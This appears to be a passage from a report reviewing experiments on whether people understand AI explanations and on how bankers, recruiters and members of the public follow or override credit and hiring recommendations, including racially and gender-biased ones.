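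Talenteria also offers video interviews with an AI interviewer. The legal officer candidate gave the same scripted answers each time and scored between 4.9 and 6.0. This is weaker evidence than the CV tests, because the interviewer asked different follow-up questions each time. According to Privacy International's *Technical Annex* (2026), the candidates answered all of these by promising to get back to the interviewer, which may have been a worse answer to some questions than to others.

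One explanation was useful. The recruiter's settings listed Java, C++, C#, Python and JavaScript as the expected answer to a question about coding languages. The candidate named three of the five, plus Rust and SQL, and got one star out of four. The software's stated reasons were that Java and C# were missing and that the candidate had named languages that weren't on the list. A recruiter who knows programming would see at once that extra languages are no reason to mark someone down. The recruiter can reject the rating on the stated reasons alone, so it hardly matters for that purpose whether the explanation was faithful.

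Talenteria (2026) accepted in its reply that scores can vary to some extent, and argued that qualified people also judge the same CV differently. They do, but a recruiter can ask a colleague to explain their judgment and argue with them about it, even if the explanation isn't perfectly accurate. Talenteria also wrote that the tests had used models from OpenAI's GPT-4 generation, and that it has since moved to the GPT-5 family and now draws more specific criteria from each job description. These changes may have made the scores more consistent. But the company releases a new version about once a month, sometimes with a new model or new scoring logic, so what a recruiter learns about how the tool scores CVs may soon be out of date.

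## Experiments that test understanding of a model

Even a faithful explanation helps a reviewer only if the reviewer reads it correctly and notices what it leaves out. Researchers have tested both abilities, mostly in members of the public, by asking questions with right answers. Participants could usually read what an explanation showed, but far fewer noticed when it lacked the information needed to answer a question.

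### Questions about a credit model

The *Explanation Navigator* study is the most detailed recent test on credit. Xuan and colleagues analysed answers from 316 people recruited through Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in research. They trained a small neural network on six inputs from FICO's data on home equity credit lines. Because few participants would know about such loans, they presented the network's output as an applicant's chance of getting a higher credit card limit.

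Half of the participants saw a feature attribution for each applicant, calculated with SHAP. The other half saw curves that showed how the applicant's score would change if one input took other values and the rest stayed the same. After studying two sample applicants, everyone answered five questions about each of two new ones:

- Which two factors had the biggest impact on the score?
- Did the current value of a given factor push the score up or down?
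- Would the score rise or fall if that factor increased?
- What single change would bring the score to 50?
- Does a given pattern hold for all applicants?

A reader can answer only the first two questions from the attribution chart, and only the third and fourth from the curves. For the rest, the right answer was "cannot tell from this explanation".

People who had only the attribution chart got 68% of the questions right when the chart contained the answer and 29% when it didn't. (These figures imply an overall score of about 44%, not the 49% in the paper.) When the curves couldn't answer a question, people who had only the curves recognised this just 16% of the time. If the options are "higher", "lower" and "cannot tell", a random guess is right a third of the time, so these people were probably not guessing and seem to have had reasons for their wrong answers.

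Xuan and colleagues had found some of those reasons in earlier interviews with nine people who had applied for credit cards but had no training in machine learning. Four thought that if a factor had lowered the score, the applicant should increase that factor. Seven assumed that the factors in a counterfactual explanation must be the most important ones. All nine judged a factor's importance from the shape of its curve and assumed that one applicant's curves applied to everyone else.

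These inferences are plausible but can lead to bad advice. According to one interviewee, the sample applicant's curve peaked at the current number of loans. If so, the score would fall whether the applicant took out another loan or paid one off. A loan officer who thought the plus or minus sign in the attribution chart showed which way to change the number of loans could give advice that lowers the score.

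The interviewees then saw all three explanations on one screen, which together answered every question, but this did not reliably correct their mistakes. They tended to pick a favourite explanation and use the others to confirm what they already thought. One had ranked the factors from the curves, thought the attribution chart matched that ranking, and wrongly concluded that curves show importance. A bank that adds a second chart to its analysts' screens may just make them more certain of a misreading.

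### Whether guided conversation helped

In the main experiment, two of the three groups for each type of explanation also practised with a chatbot. One group's chatbot told participants when the explanation on the screen could not answer their question, and why. The other group used the full version, the Explanation Navigator, which also showed them an explanation that could. Participants could not use the chatbot during the test.

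| Practice | Attribution chart, answer in the chart | Attribution chart, answer not in the chart | Curves, answer not in the curves |
|---|---|---|---|
| Explanation only | 68% | 29% | 16% |
| Chatbot that points out limits | 79% | 50% | 34% |
| Chatbot that also shows a suitable explanation | 80% | 66% | 61% |

With the full version of the chatbot, people's scores on questions the explanation could answer rose by about 13 percentage points for both types of explanation. If the chatbot had only taught people to choose "cannot tell" more often, those scores would have fallen.

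However, the design favoured the chatbot. People spent six or seven minutes talking to it, while the comparison group had no extra practice. Xuan and colleagues had also put the misreadings from the interviews into the chatbot's reference notes, and the test used the same kinds of question. The applicants in the test were new, but the lesson was close to coaching. People took the test straight after the practice, so the results don't show whether they would remember any of it a week later.

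A perfect score would not prove that someone understood the model. With the attribution chart, "cannot tell" was the right answer to three of the five questions, so a person could answer all five correctly without knowing whether more debt would raise or lower an applicant's score. *Explanation Navigator* mainly tests whether people can read an explanation. *Rules or Weights?* (2026) distinguishes between predicting the model's output and predicting the output that the explanation implies. These outputs differ if the explanation is unfaithful to the model.

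Every group in the experiment was also given an explanation, so it can't show how much people would have guessed from common sense. *Measuring User Understanding in Dialogue-based XAI Systems* (2024) describes a design that can show this, because participants predicted the model's outputs both before and after a conversation about the model.

### A chatbot that did not help

*Is Conversational XAI All You Need?* (He, Aishwarya and Gadiraju, 2025) reports an experiment in which 306 people assessed ten loan applications with a model's advice. One group saw only the advice. A second group also had a dashboard with five kinds of explanation, including SHAP values, counterfactuals and a tool for trying out changes to the application. Two more groups got the same explanations from scripted chatbots with buttons and menus. The last group could type any question to a chatbot running on GPT-4.

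He and colleagues expected people to understand the model better through conversation than through the dashboard. They asked people to name the three factors that had most influenced their own decision, and compared the answers with the SHAP ranking. People who used the scripted chatbots matched the ranking no better than those who used the dashboard. The GPT-4 group matched it significantly less well than the other groups with explanations, although it took longest, averaging 62 minutes against 34 for the dashboard group. Self-rated understanding didn't differ significantly between the dashboard and scripted chatbot groups. In the abstract, the researchers nevertheless credit conversation with better understanding, which their hypothesis test did not support.

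Comparing a reviewer's reasons with the model's top factors is a poor test of understanding. A loan officer who ignored income because they knew the model gave it too much weight would score lower than someone who copied the top three factors from the chart.

A simple explanation for the GPT-4 group's low score is that people paid more attention to the chatbot's fluent text than to the rankings. Independent thinking seems unlikely to be the reason, because this group was also the most likely to give up a correct first answer when the model disagreed.

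The two chatbot studies used different tests, so their results are hard to compare, but the chatbots' designs may explain part of the difference in results. The chatbot that helped participants checked each question against the limits of the explanation on the screen. The other, by He and colleagues, was designed to find a relevant explanation and put it into words, much like the plain chatbot that failed to correct people in Xuan and colleagues' interviews.

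### Models that people can read in full

Reviewers might make fewer mistakes if they could see the whole model instead of a summary. Xuan, Small and colleagues (2023) tested this on 200 people in the UK in *Comprehension Is a Double-Edged Sword*. One model was a single decision tree and the other was a logistic regression, the method behind many credit scorecards, though both predicted the risk of disease rather than loan default.

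Each participant saw four explanations. One was the model itself, either as a formula with a table of weights or as a drawing of the tree. The others were a chart of each input's overall importance, a counterfactual explanation, and a map of how one person's result would change if two of the inputs changed. For each explanation, participants judged two statements as "true", "false" or "cannot infer". The explanation gave enough information to judge only one of them.

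| Explanation | Correct on what it showed | Correct on what it left open |
|---|---|---|
| Map of two inputs | 85% | about 24% |
| Chart of overall importance | 68% | about 20% |
| Counterfactual explanation | 53% | 39% |
| The whole model | 50% | about 27% |

The figures marked "about" are estimates based on the paper's regression results. Random guessing would give 33% in either column.

Only half of the participants correctly judged a statement that they could have checked against the full model in front of them. Nearly 80% had little or no knowledge of machine learning, and a loan officer with an afternoon's training on a scorecard would probably do better. The comparison between explanations is also rough, because each score depends on one statement of each kind, and some statements may have been harder than others. Still, the result weakens part of the case for readable models, because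 people can misread them too.

*Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (Poursabzi-Sangdeh et al., 2021) suggests that people can follow a simple model and still miss its mistakes. Participants saw models that estimated apartment prices. They predicted the output of a simple, visible model more accurately, but did not catch its errors more often. For a bank, this means that testing whether reviewers can predict a model's output (forward simulation) can't replace testing whether they catch planted errors.

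The 2023 study also asked participants how sure they were of each answer. When the explanation showed whether a statement was true or false, participants who answered correctly were more confident than those who didn't. When the explanation did not show this, participants who recognised the gap were less confident than those who gave a definite answer anyway, at least for the importance chart and the whole model. A manager who trusted the most confident analyst could therefore be relying on someone who had read too much into the chart.

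Participants found the map and the importance chart easier to understand than the other two explanations, and they did read them better, but they were less likely to notice what was missing. *Exploring the Impact of Explainable AI and Cognitive Capabilities on Users' Decisions* (2025) found that people assessing loans reported less understanding when they had counterfactual explanations. Some of these lower ratings may reflect justified caution, so they are not enough reason on their own to avoid counterfactuals. In the 2023 study, people recognised the limits of counterfactuals more often than those of the other explanations.

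### Explanations that are partly wrong

The explanations in the 2023 study were all correct. Baer and colleagues tested what happens when explanations are incorrect, using the abstract curves described earlier. Their 200 participants, all with at least a bachelor's degree, had to predict which of two classes a simulated AI would assign to each curve. The rule was simple. One class had a peak at a particular place and the other had a valley. A coloured overlay was supposed to show participants where to look.

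In one group the overlay covered exactly the right place. In the others, 85%, 70% or 55% of it did.

| Overlay in the right place | Average share of correct predictions (guessing gives 50%) | Participants who described the rule correctly |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 69% | 14 of 51 |
| 85% | 62.5% | 17 of 51 |
| 70% | 54% | 4 of 50 |
| 55% | 52.5% | 2 of 48 |

The difference between the first two groups could be chance. In the last two groups, nobody got more than 15 of the 20 predictions right. This suggests that people can learn almost nothing from an explanation that is mostly correct, though the threshold would probably be different for a credit model.

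The 69% average with perfect explanations is also misleading, because some participants were right nearly every time while others did no better than guessing, even after 20 practice rounds with feedback. Baer and colleagues could not explain the difference. If a bank's analysts varied in the same way, their average test score would not show that some of them had understood nothing.

Participants' ratings of the explanations, including how well they felt they understood, rose with their test scores only when the explanations were fully correct. This may be partly because most scores in the other groups were close to chance, so there was little variation for the ratings to match. Still, reviewers usually can't check whether an explanation is correct, so they don't know whether their sense of understanding is reliable.

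### The illusion of understanding

Psychologists use the term "illusion of explanatory depth" for people's belief that they understand something much more deeply than they do. Chromik and colleagues applied the idea to AI explanations in 2021. According to Xuan and colleagues' summary, people who saw the reasons for individual outputs drew unsupported conclusions about how the model worked in general. The interviewees in *Explanation Navigator* made the same mistake five years later, when they assumed that one applicant's curves applied to everybody.

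Technical training doesn't prevent such mistakes. Kaur and colleagues found in 2020 that data scientists widely misused interpretability tools, programs that produce explanations like those in this section. Bank analysts have usually had less training in these tools than those data scientists.

People can also understand a model better without feeling that they do. In 2019, Cheng and colleagues tested people's understanding of a university admissions algorithm. According to a 2023 summary by Xuan and colleagues, showing people the algorithm's inner workings improved their test results but not their sense of understanding, possibly because there was so much to take in. In 2020, Hase and Bansal compared several kinds of explanation and found that people's ratings of an explanation did not predict how much it helped them anticipate the model's output.

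In the new credit study, the full chatbot more than doubled the share of unanswerable questions that people recognised, but their ratings of how easy the explanation was to understand did not change significantly. Among people shown the attribution chart, those who had also used the simpler chatbot did better on the test than the comparison group but rated the explanation as less detailed, probably because they had learned how much the chart left out. A bank that chose between these designs by asking staff whether the explanation was detailed enough would have rejected the simpler chatbot, even though it improved test results.

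Two surveys of the research, *Towards Human-centered Explainable AI* (2022) and *Towards Human-centered Design of Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)* (2024), report that perceived and actual understanding often differ. The 2024 survey uses the term "illusory confidence" for people who overestimate what they know. A simple way to look for this gap is to ask people to rate their understanding before and after a test. *With Friends Like These, Who Needs Explanations?* (2025) did this with a six-question test about software that makes recommendations to groups. If someone's rating drops after the test, the first rating was probably too high.

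### Ratings without a test

Some studies measure only how people feel about an explanation. In *Can AI Help Explain AI?*, Truss, Schmitt and Feuerriegel (2026) showed 128 people seven charts explaining the outputs of AI models. One chart was about credit risk, and another was about a model that guessed people's occupations from their biographies. Everyone saw each chart both alone and with a text written by GPT-5.6 Sol, a recent language model from OpenAI. They then rated the statement "I understand how the model works" from 1 to 5. The average rating was 3.61 without the text and 3.96 with it. Trust in the model's predictions rose from 3.76 to 4.01.

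The increase in ratings is unlikely to be due to chance, because it appeared in all seven scenarios, in an earlier group of 63 people who read texts from an older model, and among the 75 participants in the main study who passed every attention check. But it isn't evidence that participants understood the models, because nobody had to answer a question about any of them. The ratings might have risen just as much if the text had given the wrong direction for every factor in the credit chart.

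Truss and colleagues instructed the language model not only to explain the charts but also to support the idea of collaboration between people and AI, and to mention any relevant gains in accuracy. The text for a chart about faulty circuit boards said that such charts had raised inspectors' accuracy from 88.6% to 96.3%. That information may well increase someone's trust in a model without helping them understand how the model works.

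It is also unclear how closely people read the texts. Each text had six parts, but participants spent only about 5% longer on pages with a text, a difference that could be due to chance. Everyone rated the same charts with and without a text, so many could have guessed which version the researchers hoped would do better.

Truss and colleagues acknowledge that the texts may have produced either real understanding or an illusion of it, and they recommend comprehension checks for high-stakes uses. Asking the same 128 people a few questions like those Xuan and colleagues used would have helped to distinguish real understanding from the illusion.

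*Preliminary Quantitative Study on Explainability and Trust in AI Systems* (Sunny, 2025), a loan study, has the same problem. Average trust was 2.98 out of 5 without an explanation and 4.22 when people could ask the system questions. But only 15 people took part, split among four versions, so a few unusually trusting participants could account for much of the difference.

Sunny also gave participants a deliberately bad model, with about 65% accuracy, and reports that they accepted it more readily when they could follow or challenge its reasoning. The sample is too small to establish this, but if it is true, explanations that make reviewers feel they understand a model could make them less likely to object to a bad one.

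### Loan officers and recruiters

None of these experiments on credit, disease risk or abstract curves specifically sought loan officers or recruiters as participants. In *Explanation Navigator*, 81% of participants said they were less than moderately familiar even with applying for a higher credit limit. The closest evidence on professionals comes from Verheyden and colleagues, whose 70 participants included 35 HR employees. But their test covered statistics about a job-matching tool's bias, so a recruiter could do well on it without knowing why the tool had ranked one candidate above another.

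Professionals would probably do better than the public on some questions. A loan officer knows what a debt ratio is and sees hundreds of scores, whereas participants in these studies saw between two and 40 cases. An officer who guesses each score before looking at it gets the kind of feedback that Baer and colleagues gave in their practice rounds. An employer can also train reviewers on one model for several months, far longer than an online experiment can.

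The same experience could make other mistakes more likely. A loan officer who has seen many people with short job histories default may think a chart gives job history as a reason for the score when it doesn't. The officer may also predict most scores correctly just by judging the applicants, and take this as proof that they understand the model.

Familiarity with explanation tools may also increase people's confidence more than their knowledge. In Truss and colleagues' study, people who said they used such tools more often rated their understanding higher (a correlation of 0.38), but the study did not test their understanding, so these ratings can't be checked. Their reported experience is also doubtful, because 59% of this general online sample claimed to use explainable-AI tools at least once a week, and many of them may have been thinking of ordinary chatbots.

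Banks and employers could test their own staff fairly easily. In *Explanation Navigator*, the groups without a chatbot took about ten minutes on average to complete the study, including the practice and all ten questions. A bank could replace the two test applicants with files from its own records and use the explanations its analysts already see.

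## Experiments in which people review loan and hiring recommendations

Some experiments give people a model's recommendation to lend or hire and record how they use it. Bankers and recruiters in a large European study mostly ignored the recommendations. In an American study on race, members of the public followed the recommendations as much as 90% of the time.

### Bankers and recruiters in Italy and Germany

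In 2023 the European Commission's Joint Research Centre ran an experiment with 1,411 people who worked in banking or human resources in Italy and Germany. Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues reported it in a 2024 conference paper, *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*, and at greater length in *The Impact of Human-AI Interaction on Discrimination* (2025).

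The applicants were 528 members of the public who had done two tasks a few months earlier. In one, they added up as many sets of four small numbers as they could in five minutes, and got 61 right on average. In the other, they received a loan of 100 points (worth 4.30 euros), which grew to 300 points, and decided how much to repay. They could keep everything, but returned 108 points on average.

The researchers used these results to train four models, two to predict who would do the most sums (hiring) and two to predict who would repay the most (lending). The "fair" model for each task used age, education, income and an interview score. The "generic" model also used gender and nationality, and it favoured men strongly and Germans slightly. Leaving out gender and nationality lowered the lending model's measured accuracy from 92% to 85%.

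Each reviewer then saw 12 pairs of applicants and chose one person from each pair to hire or lend to. Of the reviewers, 460 had no AI, 474 had the fair AI, and 477 had the generic one. Those with an AI saw an overall grade for each applicant and a grade for each of the six characteristics, all on a five-step scale from two minuses to two pluses. These grades came from LIME, an explanation method described earlier. The generic AI might show a plus beside a man's gender and a minus beside a woman's.

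The researchers also told reviewers which kind of AI they had. They warned those with the generic AI that relying on it could lead them to discriminate, and showed them a table that listed gender as having "high" importance and male as the preferred type. Recruiters learned far less from Manatal or Talenteria in Privacy International's tests.

The reviewers' choices affected their pay. Recruiters earned four points for each sum that one of their hires solved correctly, minus a wage of 100 points. Bankers received the amount that one of their borrowers had returned.

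### Advice that reviewers mostly ignored

A reviewer who ignored the AI would choose the applicant it favoured about half the time. When one applicant's overall grade was two steps higher than the other's, the widest gap in the experiment, reviewers chose that applicant only about 55% of the time. The researchers had predicted that people would follow the fair AI more often than the generic one, but found no difference.

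Reviewers would have earned more by following the AI in every pair. The last column below shows the difference in money, at the experiment's rate of 4.3 cents per point.

| Task and AI | Average result of the applicants they chose | Result if they had followed the AI | Extra pay from following it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lending, generic AI | 109.8 points repaid | 119.8 | €0.43 |
| Lending, fair AI | 107.2 points repaid | 114.9 | €0.33 |
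| Hiring, generic AI | 59.9 correct sums | 64.8 | €0.84 |
| Hiring, fair AI | 59.9 correct sums | 61.2 | €0.22 |

These figures probably overstate the models' performance, because the researchers trained and tested them on the same 528 applicants. But reviewers without an AI did no better than if they had picked applicants at random. This is not surprising, since experience in recruitment doesn't help much in using a stranger's age, income and education to guess how fast they add up numbers. When reviewers overrode the AI, they usually had no better way to judge the applicants.

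The advice still changed whom reviewers chose. Without an AI, reviewers slightly favoured women. Gaudeul and colleagues' regression implies that they would choose a woman over an otherwise identical man about 54% of the time. This preference disappeared among reviewers with the fair AI. The 2024 paper reports that reviewers with the generic AI discriminated against women. The 2025 report describes this reversal only among male reviewers, with a weaker effect among female ones.

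The generic AI also led reviewers to choose Italians less often. The report is inconsistent about whether the generic AI influenced Italian or German reviewers more. The fair AI had no such effect, but it didn't remove the bias against Italians that German reviewers already had.

The grades for nationality influenced reviewers' choices more clearly than the grades for gender, although the generic AI gave gender much more weight. Reviewers may have found it easier to dismiss a minus for being a woman than one for being Italian.

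In *Understanding the impact of Human-AI interaction on discrimination* (2025), an EU Policy Lab news article about the study, the Joint Research Centre reported that overseers were just as likely to follow an AI whether or not it was programmed to be fair, and concluded that human oversight alone is not enough to prevent discrimination. The experiment supports this conclusion, but the article doesn't mention how rarely reviewers followed either AI. If they had always followed the generic AI, which wasn't programmed to be fair, men would have been chosen far more often. The reviewers considerably reduced the effect of its bias, but only by disregarding most of its advice, including the useful part. Article 14 of the AI Act assumes that reviewers will be more selective about which advice they disregard.

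The study also tested whether an unbiased AI could help a prejudiced reviewer discriminate more precisely. Suppose an employer hires a man over a woman unless her work would be better by at least 2 points, and the man's work would score 6 and the woman's 7. With an accurate AI, the employer sees that the gap is only 1 point and hires the man. Without it, the employer might guess 5 for the man and 8 for the woman, and hire the woman.

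Reviewers' own preferences affected their choices about equally in all three groups. If the AI had made their discrimination more precise, preferences would have mattered more when they had one. Gaudeul and colleagues take this result as reassuring, but the reassurance is weak, because an AI can't make discrimination more precise if reviewers ignore its estimates.

### Whether the reviewers understood the AI

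Reviewers with the generic AI had read a warning and could see the grades for gender and nationality, but its advice still swayed them. One possible reason is that they didn't understand what they had read. The experiment can't show whether this is true, because it barely tested whether they understood the model.

The researchers asked three check questions about the AI: what data it was based on, whether it discriminated by gender or nationality, and whether reviewers had to follow it. Reviewers could answer by remembering the instructions, without having to predict a new applicant's grade or work out how a woman's grade would change if she were a man. The researchers had also excluded 985 people for wrong answers to questions about how the experiment worked, so the rest probably understood the instructions better than the average banker or recruiter would.

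Reviewers rated their understanding of how the AI graded applicants at about 3 on a scale from 1 to 4. Reviewers who reported a better understanding were no more likely to follow the AI's advice, and neither were those who said they had relied on it. Reviewers given the generic AI rated it as fair as other reviewers rated the fair AI.

Some of them may have forgotten the warning, while others may have understood it and not minded. When the reviewers listed what they looked for in an applicant, only 17% called gender irrelevant, and only 10% said so of nationality. A reviewer who thinks nationality is a legitimate reason to refuse a loan would count a low grade for nationality in the model's favour. That reviewer could fully understand the model and still approve discriminatory decisions. In the framework of Sterz and colleagues, this reviewer lacks fitting intentions rather than knowledge.

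### What thirteen participants said afterwards

The researchers later interviewed 13 volunteers from the experiment for an hour each. Seven of them, all Italian, also joined group workshops. The report's tables give conflicting counts of how many of the 13 worked in banking (four or nine). The interviewees chose between two applicants while thinking aloud, then saw the AI's grades and commented on them.

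One Italian bank employee said she learned little from an applicant's gender. But she inferred that the German applicant probably had a better-paid job, because wages and conditions are somewhat better in Germany. She did not intend to discriminate, yet she used nationality in much the same way as the generic model did.

A German banker who saw the generic AI's grades said that "from a statistical point of view, the decision is absolutely understandable." The banker also asked whose side the AI was supposed to be on, and answered that "a bank is there to make money, not to help people." Most of the others also saw themselves as representing their employer. If company policy led to a discriminatory choice, they were generally unwilling to challenge it. This matters for laws that rely on individual reviewers to catch discrimination, because a reviewer may see it but regard it as somebody else's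 decision.

The interviews also revealed misunderstandings that the check questions had missed. Several participants thought that they could see how an applicant's characteristics fitted together, and that the AI merely added them up one by one. But all four models were tree ensembles, which don't work that way. Gaudeul and colleagues acknowledge in a footnote that LIME, which was meant to help reviewers understand the AI, had encouraged this mistake by grading each characteristic separately. The mistake gave some reviewers a false reason to trust their own judgment more.

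The researchers had trained the models before any reviewer saw them, so the AI could not have learned a reviewer's logic. One Italian HR employee still thought it had worked out theirs, saying "it already knows what I'm going to choose."

Participants thought AI was useful for processing data but doubted that it could judge an interview. They wanted a finer scale, such as 0 to 100, and guidance on when to override. Those from finance especially wanted to know how earlier recommendations had turned out, and said they would follow an AI more if it had been right before. They had no such record in the experiment, which may be one reason they gave the AI's advice so little weight.

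### Close following of racially biased advice

In *No Thoughts Just AI*, Wilson, Sim and colleagues (2025) found almost the opposite. They had 528 people in the United States screen CVs using simulated AI recommendations, some of which were racially biased. The researchers recruited members of the public through Prolific, the website used in the credit card study, though some press reports called the participants HR professionals. The largest group, 39%, said they had a small amount of experience in hiring or managing staff. Everyone received $8.65 for about 25 minutes, whatever they chose.

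For each decision, participants read a job description and five CVs and had four minutes to pick three people to interview. The 16 occupations included well-paid jobs, such as nurse practitioner and sales engineer, and low-paid jobs, such as housekeeper and usher. All five candidates were men. Two were white and two were from one other group (Black, Asian or Hispanic), and these four were about equally qualified. The fifth was plainly unqualified. Participants who did not pick him had to choose two people from one group and one from the other, so their choice always favoured one group.

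ChatGPT wrote the work histories. Forty other people rated them, and the researchers used the ratings to select four of similar quality for each job. They then added names and memberships, such as in a Black student union, to signal race.

Participants made their first decision without an AI. The next three came with neutral, moderately biased and severely biased recommendations, in random order. A neutral AI recommended one candidate from each group. A moderately biased AI favoured white candidates at the rates found in three real language models, or reversed those rates. A severely biased AI recommended both candidates from one group and neither from the other.

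| AI recommendations | High-status jobs: AI favoured white candidates | High-status jobs: participants did | Low-status jobs: AI favoured white candidates | Low-status jobs: participants did |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 49% | – | 41% |
| Neutral | 50% | 49% | 50% | 54% |
| Moderate bias towards white candidates | 74% | 75% | 77% | 70% |
| Severe bias towards white candidates | 100% | 90% | 100% | 85% |
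| Moderate bias against white candidates | 26% | 25% | 24% | 23% |
| Severe bias against white candidates | 0% | 9% | 0% | 14% |

The participants' figures are estimates from a statistical model. With moderate bias, they closely match the AI's rates, but this doesn't prove that people followed each recommendation. The three quarters of decisions that favoured white candidates may not be the same cases as the three quarters of recommendations that did. The rows on severe bias are clearer because all those recommendations pointed the same way, and people followed them between 85% and 91% of the time.

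Wilson and colleagues analyzed 1,526 of the 2,300 decisions. They dropped 429 because of an error in the recommendations and 345 because the person had picked the unqualified candidate, whom the AI never recommended. The 90% figure therefore leaves out some people who paid little attention to the CVs or the advice.

The rest may still have been thinking about their choices. The four main candidates were about equally good, so following the AI did not leave the employer with a worse hire, and a recommendation is as reasonable a way to break a tie as tossing a coin. Most of these decisions would pass an audit if examined individually. The discrimination appears only when many of them go the same way, and each participant saw just one set of severely biased recommendations. A recruiter who sees hundreds of recommendations might notice the pattern, but only by looking for it across files.

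People's opinions of the AI did not reliably show how much it influenced them. For high-status jobs, people who called its recommendations poor were still 45 percentage points less likely to favour white candidates when the AI was severely biased against those candidates than when they had no AI. People who said the recommendations had been unimportant to them changed their choices by only 4 points on average when severe bias matched racial stereotypes, but by 49 points when it went against stereotypes. Perhaps they recognised the familiar bias and resisted it. Wilson and colleagues describe this part of their analysis as exploratory.

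### The effect of taking a bias test first

About half the participants took an implicit association test before screening CVs, and the rest took it afterwards. The test measures how quickly people sort words or pictures into paired categories, here race and social status, and some employers use it in bias training. According to the paper's abstract, taking the test before screening can raise the selection of candidates who don't fit racial stereotypes by 13%.

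The evidence for this is weak. The order of the tasks changed the overall difference between high-status and low-status jobs, but no individual comparison was statistically significant. The result also doesn't show that the test protects people from a biased AI, because the effect didn't depend on which recommendations they saw, or whether they saw any. Participants' scores on the test didn't predict their decisions. The test may simply have reminded people that race was relevant to the study, and a sentence on the screen might have done the same.

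### Why one group ignored the advice and the other followed it

In both experiments, a person who ignored the AI would have agreed with it about half the time, so chance agreement does not explain the gap between 55% and 90%. But the experiments differed in so many ways that nobody can say for certain which difference caused the gap.

The most likely reason is that the American reviewers had little cause to disagree with the AI. Their candidates were equally qualified, while the applicants in the European study differed in age, education, income and interview score. The European reviewers had also just filled in a table of what they were looking for, which they could apply to every pair.

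The advice was also stronger in the American study, where a severely biased AI simply backed one group. The European reviewers saw two applicants whose overall grades were at most two steps apart, and each applicant also had six other grades. A reviewer who disagreed with one of those six could easily discount the overall grade. The Europeans had also read what the AI was based on, and those in the generic group had read that it could discriminate. The Americans had no such warning. Wilson and colleagues report that Rosenthal-von der Pütten and Sach found in 2024 that people relied less on biased recommendations when they noticed the bias. But a warning can't fully explain the European result, because people there ignored the fair AI just as much.

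Pay probably mattered less than it seems. The American participants earned the same whatever they did, but they had four minutes to review five CVs, so the recommendations were a convenient shortcut. Paying the European participants by results should have encouraged them to follow the AI, because doing so earned more. But the most they could expect to gain was less than a euro, and they couldn't tell during the experiment that the advice was good.

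If people follow a model because the options are nearly tied, this is a problem for banks that send only borderline applications to an analyst, because the analyst may have the least reason to disagree with the score in those cases.

### Better models and less careful recruiters

Fabrizio Dell'Acqua's experiment *Falling Asleep at the Wheel* (2022) suggests that professional experience does not make reviewers resist an AI's recommendations, so it may not explain why the Europeans did. Dell'Acqua hired 181 professional recruiters to assess 44 CVs each. Some worked alone, and others received recommendations from a better or a worse AI.

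Recruiters with the better AI assessed the applicants less accurately than those with the worse one. They spent less time on the CVs and were more likely to accept the recommended candidate automatically. Those with the worse AI put in more effort and learned to work with it. The more experienced recruiters accounted for most of the difference.

An accurate model is harder for a reviewer to improve on, and this experiment suggests that people also check it less carefully. A bank that switches to a more accurate credit model can't assume that its analysts will catch the same share of errors as before. If review adds nothing to a good model, employers could drop the review or change how it works rather than buy worse software.

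### Relying on a model without knowing when it is right

In *The Principles and Limits of Algorithm-in-the-Loop Decision Making* (2019), Ben Green and Yiling Chen asked people on Amazon's Mechanical Turk, a website for small paid tasks, to make predictions about loan applicants and criminal defendants. Some saw a model's estimate, presented in one of several ways. In one version, people also saw an explanation. In another, they made their own prediction first and then revised it.

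The model's estimates made people more accurate. But in every version, participants were bad at judging how accurate they or the model had been, and they did not rely on the model more when it performed better. So if loan officers become more accurate after a lender introduces a score, that is not evidence that they know when the score is wrong.

In *Investigations of Performance and Bias in Human-AI Teamwork in Hiring* (2022), Andi Peng and colleagues had participants read short biographies of real people and pick candidates for an occupation, with or without the help of a model. One model gave random predictions, one relied on the words in the text, and one was a neural network. Participants decided more accurately with the high-performing models. Some models reduced the gender bias in the final decisions, while others increased it. An employer that tests only the software or only the recruiters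 for bias could therefore misjudge the bias in its hiring.

None of this shows whether explanations would help. Jakob Schoeffer, Maria De-Arteaga and Niklas Kühl tested that in *Explanations, Fairness, and Appropriate Reliance in Human-AI Decision-Making* (2024). Participants read a person's biography and decided what that person's occupation was. They also saw an AI's recommendation, and the words that had influenced it were highlighted.

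People overrode more of the recommendations that fitted gender stereotypes when the highlighted words were obviously about gender and had nothing to do with the job. They accepted more of the AI's stereotyped mistakes when the highlighted words seemed relevant to the job. Neither kind of highlighting helped them tell correct recommendations from incorrect ones.

This may explain the result about gender and nationality in the Joint Research Centre's study. Reviewers may have discounted a minus beside "female" because it looks like prejudice, while some may have read a minus beside "Italian" as information about wages or the economy. If so, an explanation protects applicants only from discrimination that a reviewer already recognises, and it could make other kinds seem justified. The study didn't test this, though, and gender and nationality differ in other ways.

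### What a choice reveals about understanding

Reviewers were randomly assigned to different AIs, so these experiments can show that the advice changed a group's choices, but not whose choices it changed. Suppose 100 reviewers see the same pair of applicants, and 55 choose the one with the higher grade, where 50 would have done so without an AI. The advice has changed the result by five choices, but the results don't distinguish those five reviewers from the other 50.

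A reviewer's choice reveals little about what they understood, since people can follow or override a model for good or bad reasons. A few carefully designed pairs of candidates can narrow down those reasons. Suppose a generic AI favours men and younger people but gives more weight to gender. A recruiter first sees a younger man and an older woman who are alike in every other way, and later a younger woman and an older man. The AI grades the man higher both times.

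| How the recruiter decides | Younger man or older woman | Younger woman or older man |
|---|---|---|
| Follows the overall grade | Man | Man |
| Prefers women | Woman | Woman |
| Discounts the grade for gender but uses the others | Man | Woman |
| Ignores the AI and prefers younger people | Man | Woman |

The first choice alone would not distinguish a recruiter who follows the AI from one who ignores it. The second choice does, but the last two recruiters still make the same choices, although only one of them has made sense of the grades. To tell those two apart, someone would have to ask them about the model, such as what grade the older woman would have received if she had been a man. A company's records of overrides contain recruiters' choices but not their answers to such questions.

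## Field data on overrides in banks and companies

In most laboratory experiments, reviewers have no information about an applicant beyond the model's inputs, but a loan officer at work can phone the applicant and ask for more. When overrides at a real company turn out well, the reviewer may have had private information (facts about the applicant that the model lacked) or may have understood the model well enough to see where it goes wrong.

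One analyst might approve the invented applicant with a 40% risk of default because the applicant has a letter proving that the missed payment was a clerical error. This analyst has private information and needs to know almost nothing about the model. Another might approve the same loan because the model has often overestimated the risk for people in the applicant's trade. This analyst knows a weakness of the model but nothing new about the applicant. Some overrides require both kinds of knowledge. To approve the parent on leave, an analyst has to find out about the leave and realise that the formula treats temporary income as permanent.

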